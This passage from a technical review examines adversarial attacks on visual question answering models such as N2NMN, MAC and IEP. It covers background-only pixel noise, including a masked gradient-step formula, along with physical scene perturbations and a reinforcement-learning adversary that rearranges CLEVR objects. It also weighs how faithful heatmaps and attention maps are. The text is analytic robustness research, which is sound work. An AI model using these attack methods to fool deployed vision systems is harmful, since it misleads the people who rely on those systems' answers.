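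Johnson and colleagues' later module network has no masks to look at, because its modules pass on high-dimensional features. To see what such a network uses, researchers often compute the gradient, which measures how strongly the answer depends on each part of an intermediate result, and draw it as a picture. Mascharka and colleagues show that these pictures can mislead. In their picture for a step that should attend to a brown cylinder, the highlighted regions were unreliable. When they replaced the next module, which identifies colour, with one that identifies size, the picture of the earlier step changed too, even though that step comes before the replaced module and cannot be affected by it. The picture changed because the gradient is computed backwards from the answer through all the later modules.

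If an attack alters only the final step, the gradient pictures of the earlier steps may also change, and the experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that the attack moved the attention.

### Scoring heatmaps against known objects

For models without attention maps, researchers compute heatmaps after training that score each pixel's relevance to the answer. CLEVR-XAI tests whether such heatmaps highlight the right objects. It consists of 10,000 new CLEVR images with 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions like those in CLEVR. Which objects are relevant to a complex question is debatable, so Arras and colleagues provide several sets of masks. These range from masks of only the objects that the question's program must identify uniquely, to masks of every object that any of the program's operations returns.

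They trained a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image regions, and applied ten heatmap methods to it. The model answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored the methods on those. Their main measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a heatmap's total relevance that lies inside the mask. Five of the methods did as follows:

| Method | How it works | Relevance on the target object | Relevance on any object |
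|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the answer's score among the neurons of each layer, working backwards | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on the way from a neutral picture to the real one | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but drops negative signals on the way back | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | Measures how much each pixel affects the answer's score | 0.49 | 0.66 |
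| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps and enlarges the result | 0.09 | 0.32 |

All these heatmaps explain the same model, and the best method puts 85% of the relevance on the target. Grad-CAM's low score must therefore come mostly from the method rather than the model. Its score is higher on large objects, but only reaches 0.29.

The scores are somewhat inflated because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same questions they used to score it. Settings can make a large difference. For example, the score for integrated gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.27 when the method uses a black picture as its neutral starting point, as its inventors did.

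Relevance also depends on the model's confidence. On questions where the model gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, the best method's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Arras and colleagues suggest that relevance may spread over several objects when confidence is low. So a scattered heatmap after an attack could mean that the attack lowered the model's confidence without directing it to a particular wrong object.

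The approach assumes that the model uses the object the question asks about. Arras and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that the scores hardly change on questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. They concede that a model may use shadows, which lie outside the masks, to recognise shapes.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a good heatmap. According to Arras and colleagues, earlier work randomised a model's weights or training labels and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed, whereas Arras and colleagues ranked guided backpropagation above Grad-CAM. They consider the randomisation tests too remote from the predictions a heatmap is meant to explain. But an attack study needs a heatmap that changes when the model's computation changes, which is close to what those tests measure. A high score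 on CLEVR-XAI, which contains only unattacked images, is not enough to show that a heatmap does this.

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, used Grad-CAM to study attacks on ImageNet photographs. They divided each heatmap into an 8 by 8 grid and compared the five strongest cells before and after an attack. The overlap, which is one if all five cells are the same, averaged 0.393 when the attack succeeded and 0.574 when it failed. In other words, roughly three of the five cells stayed the same after a successful attack and between three and four after a failed one. (*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* also reports shifted attention on photographs.)

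Wu and colleagues suggest that successful attacks work by distracting the model, but their figures are also compatible with the changed prediction moving the heatmap. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM for the label the model predicts, so when an attack changes that label, the heatmap could move even if the attack distracted nothing. Wu and colleagues got consistent results with LIME, another heatmap method, but the same concern applies if they used it to explain the predicted label.

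### Is attention an explanation?

MAC's attention weights are part of its computation, so they avoid some of the problems with heatmaps. Researchers still dispute whether such weights explain a model's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of which words mattered. They also found very different sets of weights that led to nearly the same prediction. They argue that if a model would have given the same answer while attending to other words, its actual weights do not meaningfully explain that answer.

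Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the result about correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had removed the part of a trained model that computes the weights and searched for other weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. A model that reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number can also reach that number in many ways, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

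They also trained models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal. On a task of sorting news articles, the F1 score only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there. On detecting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In another experiment, they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights were usually less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. When they used the imitators' weights to guide a simpler model, it did much worse than with the original weights on three of four tasks (0.592 against 0.824 on film-review sentences, for example). The original weights evidently contained some information about which words mattered.

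Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible, meaning convincing to people, or faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer. A map that highlights the green cube when the question is about the green cube is plausible, but studying an attack requires a map that is faithful.

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's answers concerns text, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, so it is not obvious how much of it applies to CLEVR. When a question asks for an object's colour, moving all the attention from a green cube to a red one should change the answer, so fewer attention maps can produce the same answer. On a yes/no question, many different maps can lead to "yes". SHAPES contains only yes/no questions, so a shift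 of attention there is weaker evidence about the cause of an error than on a CLEVR question about colour.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to the swap described earlier, because the swap detaches the map from the part of the model that computes it. The objection is weaker here because the model itself produced the inserted map for the same scene and question.

Another test needs no map from a second run. It involves removing parts of the input in order of importance and recording how soon the answer changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith did this with words and found that attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. Removing regions of an attacked CLEVR image in the same way could show whether the wrong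 answer depends on the region with the most attention.

### Do modules do what their names say?

Module networks raise a further problem, because people interpret a module's map by the module's name, and the module may not do the job its name suggests. If the map of a module called "find" lands on the wrong object, that doesn't necessarily mean finding has failed. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether modules do the jobs their names suggest. They used NLVR2, in which a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, and had experts mark the objects that each module should return in 536 examples.

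Their most accurate module network answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, but its modules' outputs matched the experts' markings with an F1 score of only 0.11. The best possible score was 0.89, because the model could only choose among regions an object detector had proposed. In one example, the model counted three objects correctly even though its find module gave meaningless values to most regions. The count module had access to the image features and had apparently learned to find the objects itself.

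Using a count module without access to the features, training find and filter on labelled objects beforehand, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each module raised the faithfulness score to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7%. The least faithful network also tended to do best on new kinds of sentences, so ordinary training may do little to make modules faithful.

N2NMN's count module receives only the attention map, so it cannot do find's work in this way, but the describe and compare modules might. Hu and colleagues give a milder example from CLEVR. In a question about something to the right of a metallic red object, the module that should only find the red object also used the word "right". They suggest that it used the word to focus on the left half of the picture, where an object with something to its right is more likely to be. A test that requires every find module to search the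 whole scene would record an error here, even though nobody had attacked the image.

Before interpreting an attacked map, an experimenter has to check that the same module marks the right objects in unaltered scenes. Mascharka and colleagues showed that modules can pass this check on CLEVR. If the module passes, and restoring its original map also restores the answer, the experimenter can reasonably conclude that the attack worked by moving the attention. Without the restoration test, a shifted map shows only that the attack changed both the map and the answer. Even if the map is unchanged, the attack may have altered the features being read.

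Even a successful swap does not show why the attention moved. The model computes its maps from image features, which the attack alters first. The map in the example may have moved to the red cube because the attack made the green cube look less like a cube, because it made the red one look like a better match for "right of the sphere", or because the model's attention had already left the sphere a step earlier. The earlier maps can reveal the third cause, but distinguishing between the first two requires examining the features.

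## Noise confined to the background: one attack on SHAPES, CLEVR and VQA v2.0

An attack can change the features a model computes for an object without changing any of the object's pixels. Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise*, used this in a targeted attack that adds noise only to the background of an image. They tested it on N2NMN and MAC with questions from SHAPES, CLEVR and VQA v2.0, so their results allow some comparison between synthetic scenes and photographs.

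An attacker can confine the noise in this way with one addition to the gradient step. Let m be a mask, an array with a one for every background pixel and a zero for every pixel of an object. Each step is then

x_new = x_old − α · m · sign(∇ₓ loss(x_old, q, t)).

The minus sign reduces the loss for the target answer t. Pixels where the mask is zero keep their original values no matter how many steps the attacker takes.

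Restricting the noise to the background makes it easier to argue that the correct answer has stayed the same. Strong noise on a green sphere could turn it blue, making "blue" the correct answer. Noise beside the sphere can't do that, but it could add something to the scene. One CLEVR question in the *Supplementary material for "Attacking VQA Systems via Adversarial Background Noise"* is "Are any big red matte things visible?", and both models switch from "no" to "yes" under attack. If the noise were strong enough to paint such an object on the empty floor, "yes" would be right. For questions about whether something exists, or how many there are, the noise therefore also has to be faint. It probably was, since Chaturvedi and Garain had to scale up the differences between the original and attacked images to make them apparent.

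An attacker who may change the whole picture can also use any noise that works on the background alone. With the same limit on strength and a good enough search, that attacker would do at least as well. A high success rate for background noise therefore shows that the model is vulnerable to whole-image attacks too, but a low rate is little evidence about how it would handle them.

Noise beside an object can change N2NMN's answer about the object by changing the object's features. N2NMN divides a CLEVR picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels, but each convolutional layer of VGG-16 mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so the features of a single cell depend on a square of up to 212 by 212 pixels, or 29% of the picture. Much of that square is usually empty floor, and noise there can change the features of a green cube without changing the cube's pixels. Noise can also raise the attention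 on empty cells, which can change a count because N2NMN's count module uses all 150 cells, including those without an object.

Object detectors have a similar weakness. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) added imperceptible patches of noise to the background, and mainstream detectors then correctly found significantly fewer objects.

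### What counts as background

The background of a generated scene can be defined exactly, because a second rendering like that of Arras and colleagues gives the outline of every object. But shadows fall outside the outlines, where an attacker may put noise, so the noise can still alter evidence a model may use to recognise an object.

According to *From text to multimodal* (Yigit and Amasyali, 2024), a survey of attacks on question-answering systems, the background attack finds the objects in a photograph with Faster R-CNN, a network that draws a rectangular box around each one. Every pixel outside the boxes counts as background.

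The detector's boxes can mark too much or too little of the image as foreground. The box around a person with outstretched arms includes a good deal of background, which the attacker cannot alter. An object that the detector misses counts as background, and the attacker may put noise on it. Missing a person at the back of a crowd would matter for "How many people are in the photo?", one of the photograph questions in the supplementary material.

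Some questions are about the background itself. If someone asks what covers the ground and the detector draws no box around the snow, the attacker is allowed to alter the pixels that show the answer. The share of the image open to attack also varies between photographs. If boxes cover 80% of one photograph and 20% of another, the attacker can alter four times as large a share of the second.

### Wrong answers of the right kind and of the wrong kind

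Chaturvedi and Garain ran the attack in two settings. In the same-category setting, the target is the same kind of answer as the original, such as another colour in place of a colour. In the different-category setting it is another kind of answer, such as a number in place of a colour. With CLEVR's 28 answers, a colour question has 7 possible targets of the first sort and 20 of the second, and a yes/no question has 1 and 26. The supplementary material gives these examples of successful attacks:

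| Question | Model and dataset | Original answer | Same-category attack | Different-category attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a big matte thing; what shape is it? | N2NMN, CLEVR | sphere | cylinder | metal |
| How many things are metal cylinders or metal blocks? | MAC, CLEVR | 2 | 7 | red |
| How many people are in the photo? | N2NMN, VQA v2.0 | 1 | 6 | brown |

The same-category attack is more worrying in practice because its wrong answers are harder to notice. Someone who asks how many people are in a photo might accept "6" but would know that "brown" is wrong. The different-category attack is a better test of how far an attacker can push a model, though.

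The answer categories, like the background, are exact only in the generated data. Each CLEVR answer belongs to one category, whereas an answer such as "orange" to a question about a photograph might be a colour or a fruit. SHAPES has no different-category setting because its only answers are yes and no.

### The success rates

For SHAPES, Chaturvedi and Garain combined the validation and test sets. For the other two datasets, they selected questions from the validation sets.

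| Dataset | Image-question pairs | Model | Same category | Different category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES | validation and test sets | N2NMN | 68.9% | not possible |
| CLEVR | 1,000 | N2NMN | 100% | 22.3% |
| CLEVR | 1,000 | MAC | 100% | 73.9% |
| VQA v2.0 | 500 | N2NMN | "high" | no rate in the abstract |

The abstract describes the same-category success rate on VQA v2.0 as high but gives no figure. The supplementary material also includes examples of successful different-category attacks on photographs, but we can't tell from examples how often such attacks work. All of its VQA v2.0 examples involve N2NMN, so the comparison across the three datasets probably uses only that model.

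N2NMN's 22.3% corresponds to 223 of 1,000 pairs. Another thousand pairs would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error measures by how much:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.223 × 0.777/1,000) ≈ 0.0132.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 19.7% to 24.9%. For MAC's 73.9%, it runs from 71.2% to 76.6%. The gap between the models is far too large to come from sampling error.

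The formula doesn't work at 100%, where it gives an interval of zero width. But if 0.3% of all such pairs resisted the attack, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So the true same-category rates on CLEVR are probably above 99.7%.

These intervals account only for the choice of pairs. Retraining the model, choosing other targets or searching for longer could change the rates by more than the intervals suggest. Copies of MAC that performed almost identically on CLEVR differed widely on the *CLOSURE* questions, and they might also differ under attack.

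The SHAPES figure is less certain than its sample size suggests. If the validation set is as large as the 1,024-pair test set described earlier, the combined sample has 2,048 pairs but only 32 different questions, each with 64 pictures. Treating all the pairs as independent gives an interval of 66.9% to 70.9%. If the attack fooled the model on either all 64 pictures for a question or none of them, the sample would amount to only 32 independent observations, and the interval would run from 53% to 85%. The right width is presumably somewhere in between.

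An attack counts as a success only if the model gives the exact target answer. In an example from the supplementary material, the question asks for the colour of a big matte thing and the target is "cube", but N2NMN answers "cylinder". This counts as a failure even though the attack got the model to name a shape when asked for a colour. N2NMN therefore probably gave some answer of the wrong kind in more than 22.3% of cases.

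Another issue is whether the sample includes questions that the model got wrong before the attack. If the model gets a yes/no question wrong, the only same-category target is the correct answer, so a "successful" attack corrects the model. This can't happen in the different-category setting, where the target is always wrong.

Chaturvedi's doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (2022), summarizes the work as showing that minimal background noise easily fools VQA systems into giving answers from the same category and from a different one. "Easily" seems fair for MAC but is too strong for N2NMN in the different-category setting, where the attack missed its target on 777 of 1,000 pairs.

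### Why N2NMN rarely gives an answer of the wrong kind

Chaturvedi and Garain's abstract mentions a strong rationale for N2NMN's robustness to different-category attacks but doesn't spell it out. The model's architecture suggests one.

Something after N2NMN's feature extraction probably blocks a change of answer category, most likely the module that produces the answer. The noise is strong enough to affect the features, because the same-category attack worked on every CLEVR pair. Noise in the image can't change N2NMN's layout, but that probably doesn't explain the resistance, because it can't change MAC's control states either, and MAC gave the different-category target 73.9% of the time.

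N2NMN has several such modules. If its layouts follow CLEVR's functional programs, as they do in the first stage of training, the modules divide the questions up like this:

| Module | What it reads | Answers that can be correct in training |
|---|---|---|
| exist | one attention map | yes, no |
| count | one attention map | numbers |
| eq_count, more, less | two attention maps | yes, no |
| compare | two attention maps, image features, question words | yes, no |
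| describe | one attention map, image features, question words | colours, shapes, sizes, materials |

Each of these modules outputs a score for every possible answer, as Hu and colleagues specify, so the count module could in principle answer "red". But each training step raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the others. The correct answer for the count module is always a number, so training only lowers its scores for "red", "cube", "yes" and the 14 other answers that aren't numbers.

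The module therefore learns to keep the scores of all 17 answers low, but almost nothing that distinguishes them from one another. Noise designed to produce "red" has to raise its score above those of the numbers and the other 16 answers, using little more than differences left over from the random initial weights. What the exist module has learned doesn't help, because exist and count have the same structure but separate weights.

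MAC has one classifier for all questions. It learns from colour questions which memories go with "red", and it uses the same weights when the question asks for a number. An attacker can try to push the memory towards one that would normally follow a colour question. The classifier also receives the question, which may be why 26.1% of the attempts failed.

N2NMN's describe module is an intermediate case, because it handles four kinds of answer with the same weights. It computes

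y = W₁ᵀ(W₂s ⊙ W₃x_txt),

where s is the sum of the image features under the attention map, x_txt is the vector from the question's words, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. The words act rather like a row of volume controls on the visual information. A question about colour can turn up what separates red from green and turn down what separates cubes from cylinders. Noise in the image can change s but has no access to the controls. This would fit the near miss above, where the attack moved N2NMN from a colour to a shape but couldn't get it to the right shape.

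If this explanation is correct, most of the 223 successes should come from questions about colour, shape, size and material, and few from counting or yes/no questions. The change from "sphere" to "metal" fits. The change from "1" to "brown" on a photograph looks like a counterexample, but Hu and colleagues derived the layouts for photographs from a grammatical parse of the question, so a module that had learned several kinds of answer may have been responsible. A breakdown of the 1,000 CLEVR attacks by question type would be a much better test than a few published examples. (On photographs, *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* also finds N2NMN somewhat more robust than another VQA model, and links failed attacks to targets that don't fit the question.)

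This kind of robustness is of little use. A filter that rejects "red" as an answer to "how many" would give any model the same protection, but it would not stop the same-category attack, which succeeded against N2NMN every time on CLEVR.

### What the comparison across datasets can show

Chaturvedi and Garain's abstract gives no reason for choosing these three datasets. The results show that an attacker can use background noise to make N2NMN give a chosen wrong answer on photographs as well as synthetic scenes, so this much of the finding carries over.

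The success rates transfer less well, even between the two synthetic datasets. The same-category attack always worked on CLEVR but failed on 31.1% of the pairs on SHAPES. This is surprising at first because SHAPES is by far the simpler dataset, but a few differences could explain it.

The first is the part of the model that turns pixels into features. For SHAPES, Hu and colleagues gave N2NMN a simple network of two convolutional layers, trained from scratch with the rest of the model, instead of VGG-16. With so few layers, the features of a cell probably depend on a smaller neighbourhood, so less of the background noise reaches the features of an object.

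SHAPES pictures also have fewer numbers for the attacker to change, 2,700 against 460,800 for a CLEVR picture at the size N2NMN uses. If the shapes cover half of a picture, only 1,350 are left in the background. In the simplified linear model from earlier, this would halve the largest possible shift in the score, from 0.81 to 0.405.

The attack's success may also depend on the direction of the change. To turn "no" into "yes", an attacker has to create a false sign of an object, which can be done in the background, whereas turning "yes" into "no" requires suppressing an object whose own pixels can't be altered. The supplementary material shows N2NMN switching from "no" to "yes" on "is a circle right of a blue shape?" and "is a blue shape right of a triangle?". Two selected examples prove very little, but the 68.9% rate could well be the average of a high rate in one direction and a low rate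 in the other.

CLEVR and VQA v2.0 are even harder to compare because more things differ between them. Hu and colleagues trained a separate N2NMN for photographs, and their most accurate version computes its features with ResNet-152, a much deeper network than VGG-16. The set of possible answers and the method of separating background from objects also differ. Any gap between the success rates could come from one of these differences rather than from the use of photographs.

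Questions that N2NMN answers without using the image also make it seem more robust on photographs than it is. In tests of *Mimic and Fool* (2019), another attack that Chaturvedi worked on, such questions would make the model seem less robust. That attack succeeds if N2NMN gives the same answer to an artificial image as to the original photograph, so it would always succeed against a model that ignores the image. The experiment therefore starts with 5,208 pairs for 1,000 photographs and discards every pair for which N2NMN gives the same answer to a blank image as to the photograph. Applying this filter to the 500 pairs from VQA v2.0 would leave mostly questions on which the noise had a chance to work.

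An experimenter could also test some of the other differences on CLEVR alone. One option is to attack the same copy of N2NMN twice on the same questions, first with the exact outlines of the objects and then with a detector's boxes. Any change in the success rate would come from the definition of the background. Another is to train N2NMN on CLEVR with the small network used for SHAPES. If the same-category rate then fell well below 100%, the lower rate on SHAPES would probably be due more to the model's vision than to the simplicity of the pictures.

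## Attacks that move the objects instead of altering pixels

An experimenter with the scene graph of a CLEVR image can move a sphere, dim a lamp or make a metal cube matte, and Blender will render the new scene without any trace of editing. A program can then usually work out whether the original answer is still correct. To make such a change to a photograph, someone would have to rearrange the scene and photograph it again, or have a generative model repaint the picture, as *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) does to change the lighting. People would then have to check the answer themselves.

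Take the scene with the red cube, the blue sphere, the green cube and the grey cylinder, and the question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" Give each object a position on the floor, where the first coordinate runs from left to right as the camera sees it and the second from front to back. The red cube is at (−2, 1), the sphere at (0, −1), the green cube at (1, 0) and the cylinder at (2, 2). The correct answer is green. Now move only the sphere and rerun the question's functional program:

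| New position of the sphere | Cubes to its right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, −0.5) | green | the answer is still green |
| (−2.5, −0.5) | red and green | the question has no single answer |
| (2.5, −0.5) | none | the question has no answer |

Only the first move makes a fair test, and it also shows how moving an object can expose a shortcut. The green cube is nearest to the sphere in the original scene, but after the first move the red cube is nearest, although it is still on the left. A model that had learned to name the colour of the nearest cube would be right before the move and wrong after it.

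### Small changes to surfaces, light and position

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) put a renderer in front of a model and changed the physical parameters of the scene instead of the pixels. The model's answer is f(r(X), q), where X is the scene parameters, r the renderer, f the model and q the question; the attacker changes X. They ran an untargeted attack on the released version of IEP, the later module network by Johnson and colleagues, which turns the question into a program and assembles modules to match. They picked 100 test images at random from those on which IEP answered every associated question correctly.

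The experiments used two renderers. The first is differentiable, so the gradient can pass from the answer back through the model and the renderer to the physical parameters. These are the surface normals (the direction each visible point of a surface faces), the illumination and the material. The attacker changes them with the same kind of gradient steps as in a pixel attack, and no pixel may end up more than 18 brightness levels from its original value.

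| What the attack changes | Success rate | Typical change to a pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.33% | 0.5 |
| Surface normals | 83.67% | 1.7 |
| Illumination | 48.67% | 2.4 |
| Material | 8.33% | 3.1 |
| All three physical properties | 90.67% | 2.2 |

These percentages are all multiples of a third of a percent, so the denominator is probably 300 image-question pairs, with three questions per image. If so, the pixel attack succeeded on 289 pairs and the material attack on 25.

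The 90.67% for physical attacks, which is close to the result for pixel attacks, probably comes mostly from changing the surface normals. The attacker can set a separate normal for every pixel, which gives almost as much freedom as pixel noise and amounts to covering the objects with tiny bumps. Illumination and material are properties of a whole scene or object, so changing one number alters many pixels at once. Attacks that changed them worked much less often, although they would be easier to carry out in a real room. Altering the material was no more effective against questions about material than against other questions, because the limit on visible change allowed only small alterations.

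The second renderer is Blender, which produces better pictures and also lets the attacker move, rotate and recolour objects. It provides no gradient, so Zeng and colleagues estimated one as a black-box attacker does, here by nudging each physical parameter up and down by a small amount d:

slope ≈ (loss at X + d − loss at X − d) / 2d.

A scene has few such parameters. Three lamps have 12 in total, and each object has three for colour and two for position, so a scene with five objects has 37 before counting rotations. A CLEVR picture at the size N2NMN uses has 460,800 pixel values. Within 500 steps, the attack through Blender's parameters succeeded on 22 of 100 targets, and the same kind of search on pixels succeeded on 66. The pixel search reached 93 after 1,200 steps, but Zeng and colleagues stopped the Blender search at 500 because of the computation required, so 22 is best treated as a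 minimum. They acknowledge that a better search might succeed on more targets.

Many of the 22 successes relied mainly on shifting the colour of the object the question was about. A large enough shift would change the correct answer, but Zeng and colleagues inspected the pictures and judged that this had not happened. Rerunning the functional program could not check their judgement, because CLEVR's scene graph stores colour as a word and has no rule for when a green cube stops being green. Changes in position are easier to check, because the generator computes "left" and "behind" from coordinates.

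Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce pixel noise by physical means. For 233 rendered pictures of single objects, they first found pixel changes that fooled an image classifier, then searched for surface normals, lighting and materials that would produce the same picture. With one classifier, AlexNet, the re-rendered picture still got the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in the great majority it got the correct label again. Either most pixel noise corresponds to no physical scene, or their search failed to find the scenes that exist. Either way, a model's weakness to pixel noise is poor evidence that rearranging the scene would fool it.

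### An adversary that rearranges the scene

The Blender attack has to keep the picture almost unchanged, which rules out most object movements. In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) drop this requirement and let the adversary move every object any distance within the scene, provided the correct answer stays the same. They argue that a model that reasons properly should give the same answer for all such arrangements.

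The adversary is itself a neural network, and it learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying moves and receiving rewards. One round goes like this:

1. The adversary receives the question and the scene graph, with each object's position, colour, shape, material and size.
2. It chooses one of seven shifts along each floor axis for every object. With ten objects, this allows 49¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10¹⁶.
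3. One check rejects the new scene if it breaks the limits that CLEVR's own generator uses. Every object must have at least 200 visible pixels, for example, and coordinates must stay between −3 and 3.
4. Another check reruns the functional program and rejects the scene if the question no longer has an answer or has a different one.
5. Blender renders the scenes that pass, and the attacked model answers the question about the old picture and the new one.
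6. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if a correct answer changed, 0.1 if an already wrong answer changed, −0.1 if the answer stayed the same, and −0.8 if a check rejected the scene.

Without the limits in step 3, the adversary learned to spread the objects out until the camera seemed to have moved away. Models then mistook large cubes for small ones because the scenes looked unlike those they were trained on.

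This is a black-box attack, and the adversary has no access even to the model's probabilities. It does, however, use the exact scene graph. A second version takes the image as input instead, but it still needs the scene graph to carry out and check its moves.

Mouselinos and colleagues call a set of image-question pairs a mini-game. They trained a separate adversary for each game, with 10, 100 or 1,000 pairs, and ran each size thirty times. The attacked models were:

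- SAN, which attends to the image in two or more successive steps
- RN, the kind of Relation Network that Arras and colleagues used to test heatmaps
- FiLM, in which the question rescales the image features
- IEP
- TbD, the *Transparency by Design* model
- MDETR, a transformer (a network built around attention) that detects the objects a text refers to
- the State-Input Transformer, their own model, which receives the scene graph instead of a picture

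In the table, the accuracy drop is the share of cases in which the adversary changed a correct answer. The consistency drop counts every changed answer, whether or not the original was correct. The three figures in each of these columns are averages for games of 10, 100 and 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop (%) | Consistency drop (%) | Lowest accuracy in a game of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
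| SAN | 72.1% | 14.2 / 8.3 / 2.5 | 23.9 / 10.7 / 3.5 | 28.0% |
| RN | 93.2% | 13.6 / 8.2 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 10.5 / 3.3 | 47.0% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 12.7 / 7.3 / 2.4 | 14.8 / 7.8 / 3.1 | 48.0% |
| State-Input Transformer | 96.8% | 7.7 / 2.1 / 1.1 | 8.5 / 2.3 / 1.2 | 77.0% |
| IEP | 96.9% | 13.0 / 6.8 / 2.8 | 13.9 / 6.9 / 2.9 | 48.0% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 5.1 / 2.5 / 1.1 | 5.3 / 3.8 / 1.1 | 69.0% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 6.0 / 3.6 / 1.2 | 6.6 / 4.9 / 1.3 | 60.0% |

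The last column appears to show each model's accuracy on the whole dataset multiplied by the fraction of the ten answers that the adversary failed to overturn. It cannot show accuracy on the ten questions alone, because no model can score 48.0% on ten questions. FiLM answered all ten correctly before the attack, and the adversary probably overturned five, which would give 96.2% × 0.5 = 48.1%, close to the reported 48.0%. The same calculation reproduces the other figures to within a percentage point, with between two and six overturned answers.

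In his doctoral thesis, *Visual and Language Reasoning in Deep Learning Models*, Mouselinos (2025) describes the result as a fall in FiLM's accuracy from 96.2% to 48.0%. This compares an average over the whole dataset with the worst game of ten. FiLM's average after the attack was 83.9% in games of ten and 93.8% in games of 1,000. Mouselinos also states that all the models fell well below the human score of 92.6% on CLEVR. This is true of the worst games, but in the average game of ten TbD still scored 94.0% and MDETR 93.7%.

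The drops shrink as the games grow, although the attacked models stay the same. An adversary with 1,000 pairs has a harder learning problem because it must learn moves that work for all of them. Even the drops for games with ten pairs are therefore lower bounds on how often a fooling arrangement exists.

In games of ten, the adversary changed 23.9% of SAN's answers, but only 14.2% of all SAN's answers went from correct to wrong. For TbD, the figures are 5.3% and 5.1%, so nearly every change made a correct answer wrong.

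### Why the most accurate models held up best

Mouselinos and colleagues found that TbD and MDETR, the models with the highest clean accuracy, were also the most robust. This is roughly what one should expect, because a scene that passes both checks is close to one that CLEVR's generator might have produced. The adversary is therefore searching for errors the model would make on ordinary test scenes, and a more accurate model makes fewer of them. CLEVR-CoGenT and *CLOSURE*, by contrast, test combinations that the training data leaves out.

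High clean accuracy gives no such protection against pixel noise. The same-category background attack always worked on MAC, which has near-perfect clean accuracy on CLEVR. Noisy pictures are unlike anything in the training or test data, so a test score is a poor guide to how a model will handle them. Pixel attacks succeed far more often than attacks that move objects, but an error on a rearranged scene is better evidence of how reliable the model is in normal use.

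Clean accuracy doesn't explain all the differences, though. IEP and the State-Input Transformer have almost the same accuracy, 96.9% and 96.8%, yet in games of 100 the adversary overturned 6.8% of IEP's answers and only 2.1% of the State-Input Transformer's. The State-Input Transformer does about as well under attack as the two most accurate models. It doesn't have to recognise anything in an image, which suggests that some of the other models' errors begin in visual recognition. But it also differs from IEP in design, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of vision.

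Random arrangements of the objects rarely fool the models. Mouselinos and colleagues took games of ten in which the adversary had succeeded and had a program place the objects at random instead, with up to 5,000 tries per pair and the same two checks. Accuracy fell by 0.0% to 0.7%. They conclude that the models are statistically robust but have weaknesses that a trained adversary can find.

The figures are hard to reconcile with the models' ordinary error rates. TbD gets 0.9% of CLEVR's questions wrong. At that rate, 50,000 random rearrangements would yield about 450 errors, or 45 if only a tenth of them were valid scenes. Yet its reported drop is zero. Perhaps its errors are concentrated on a few questions that were not in the game, or perhaps the calculation averages over tries instead of counting the pairs on which at least one try worked. In the second case, the random program's drop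 and the adversary's would measure different things.

When Mouselinos and colleagues added rearranged scenes to RN's training, its robustness improved only marginally and its clean accuracy fell slightly. They also generated every arrangement of two or three objects on a 7 by 7 grid (2,401 and 117,649 scenes), and every arrangement of three movable objects with a fixed fourth. They then trained RN, FiLM and TbD on part of each set and tested them on the rest. The share of arrangements a model needed in training to handle the others grew with the number of objects and the number of reasoning steps in the questions.

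### Errors of sight and errors of reasoning

A model can fail on a rearranged scene because it misperceives the objects or because it perceives them correctly and draws the wrong conclusion. Mouselinos and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by comparing what happens inside four of the models before and after a successful attack.

In SAN, FiLM and TbD, the attention maps or heatmaps changed. TbD's are the most informative because it produces one for each step. Its programs stayed the same, because only the picture changed, and so did its maps until the last step. In one example, attention at that step spread to a grey cube irrelevant to the answer. In another, the question asked about objects *other* than a big yellow ball, but attention peaked near that ball. MDETR still identified all the objects correctly in the examples, so Mouselinos and colleagues attribute its errors to reasoning.

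The examples don't show whether the shifted attention caused the wrong answers, because the original maps were not put back into the attacked run. When a map goes wrong only at the last step, the model may have gotten an object's position wrong or misapplied the word "other".

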